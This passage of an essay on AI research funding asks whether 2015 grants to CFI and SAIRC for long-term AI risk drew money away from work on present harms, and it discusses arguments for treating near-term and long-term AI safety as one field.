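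The experiments are strong evidence about what individuals worry about soon after reading a text. They don't show how governments divide their time or how funders divide their money, which matter more for research posts. The two 2015 grants probably didn't take money away from work on AI's present harms. Musk gave his $10 million because he was worried about advanced AI, and nothing suggests that he would otherwise have funded work on biased hiring software. Without CFI, the Leverhulme Trust's money could have gone to a centre on almost any subject. A proposal on the present harms of AI could have lost to Price's group within Cambridge or at the Trust, but there is no record of such a proposal.

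In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) question the division between near-term and long-term risks. They argue that AI safety should mean any work that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether the harm is bias, misinformation, loss of privacy or extinction. Funders would then compare projects on their merits, regardless of when the harm might occur. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, at CFI, had similarly written in 2019 that the split was a mistake and that the connections between near-term and long-term concerns deserved more attention. For example, an algorithm that nobody can explain is a problem for someone it denies a loan today, and could be a much larger one if people later use it for more important decisions.

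CFI can therefore answer the third criticism by pointing to its wider remit, which it acted on. It was studying the ethics of algorithms within three years of opening, and the permanent posts it later recruited for are in AI ethics and the social science of AI. SAIRC has no such defence, because its founders chose to work only on the long term, though few others were doing so in 2015. CFI's wider remit also had a drawback for some of its original supporters, because each researcher it hired to study present harms was one it did not hire to study superintelligence, the danger that had first brought Price and Tallinn together.
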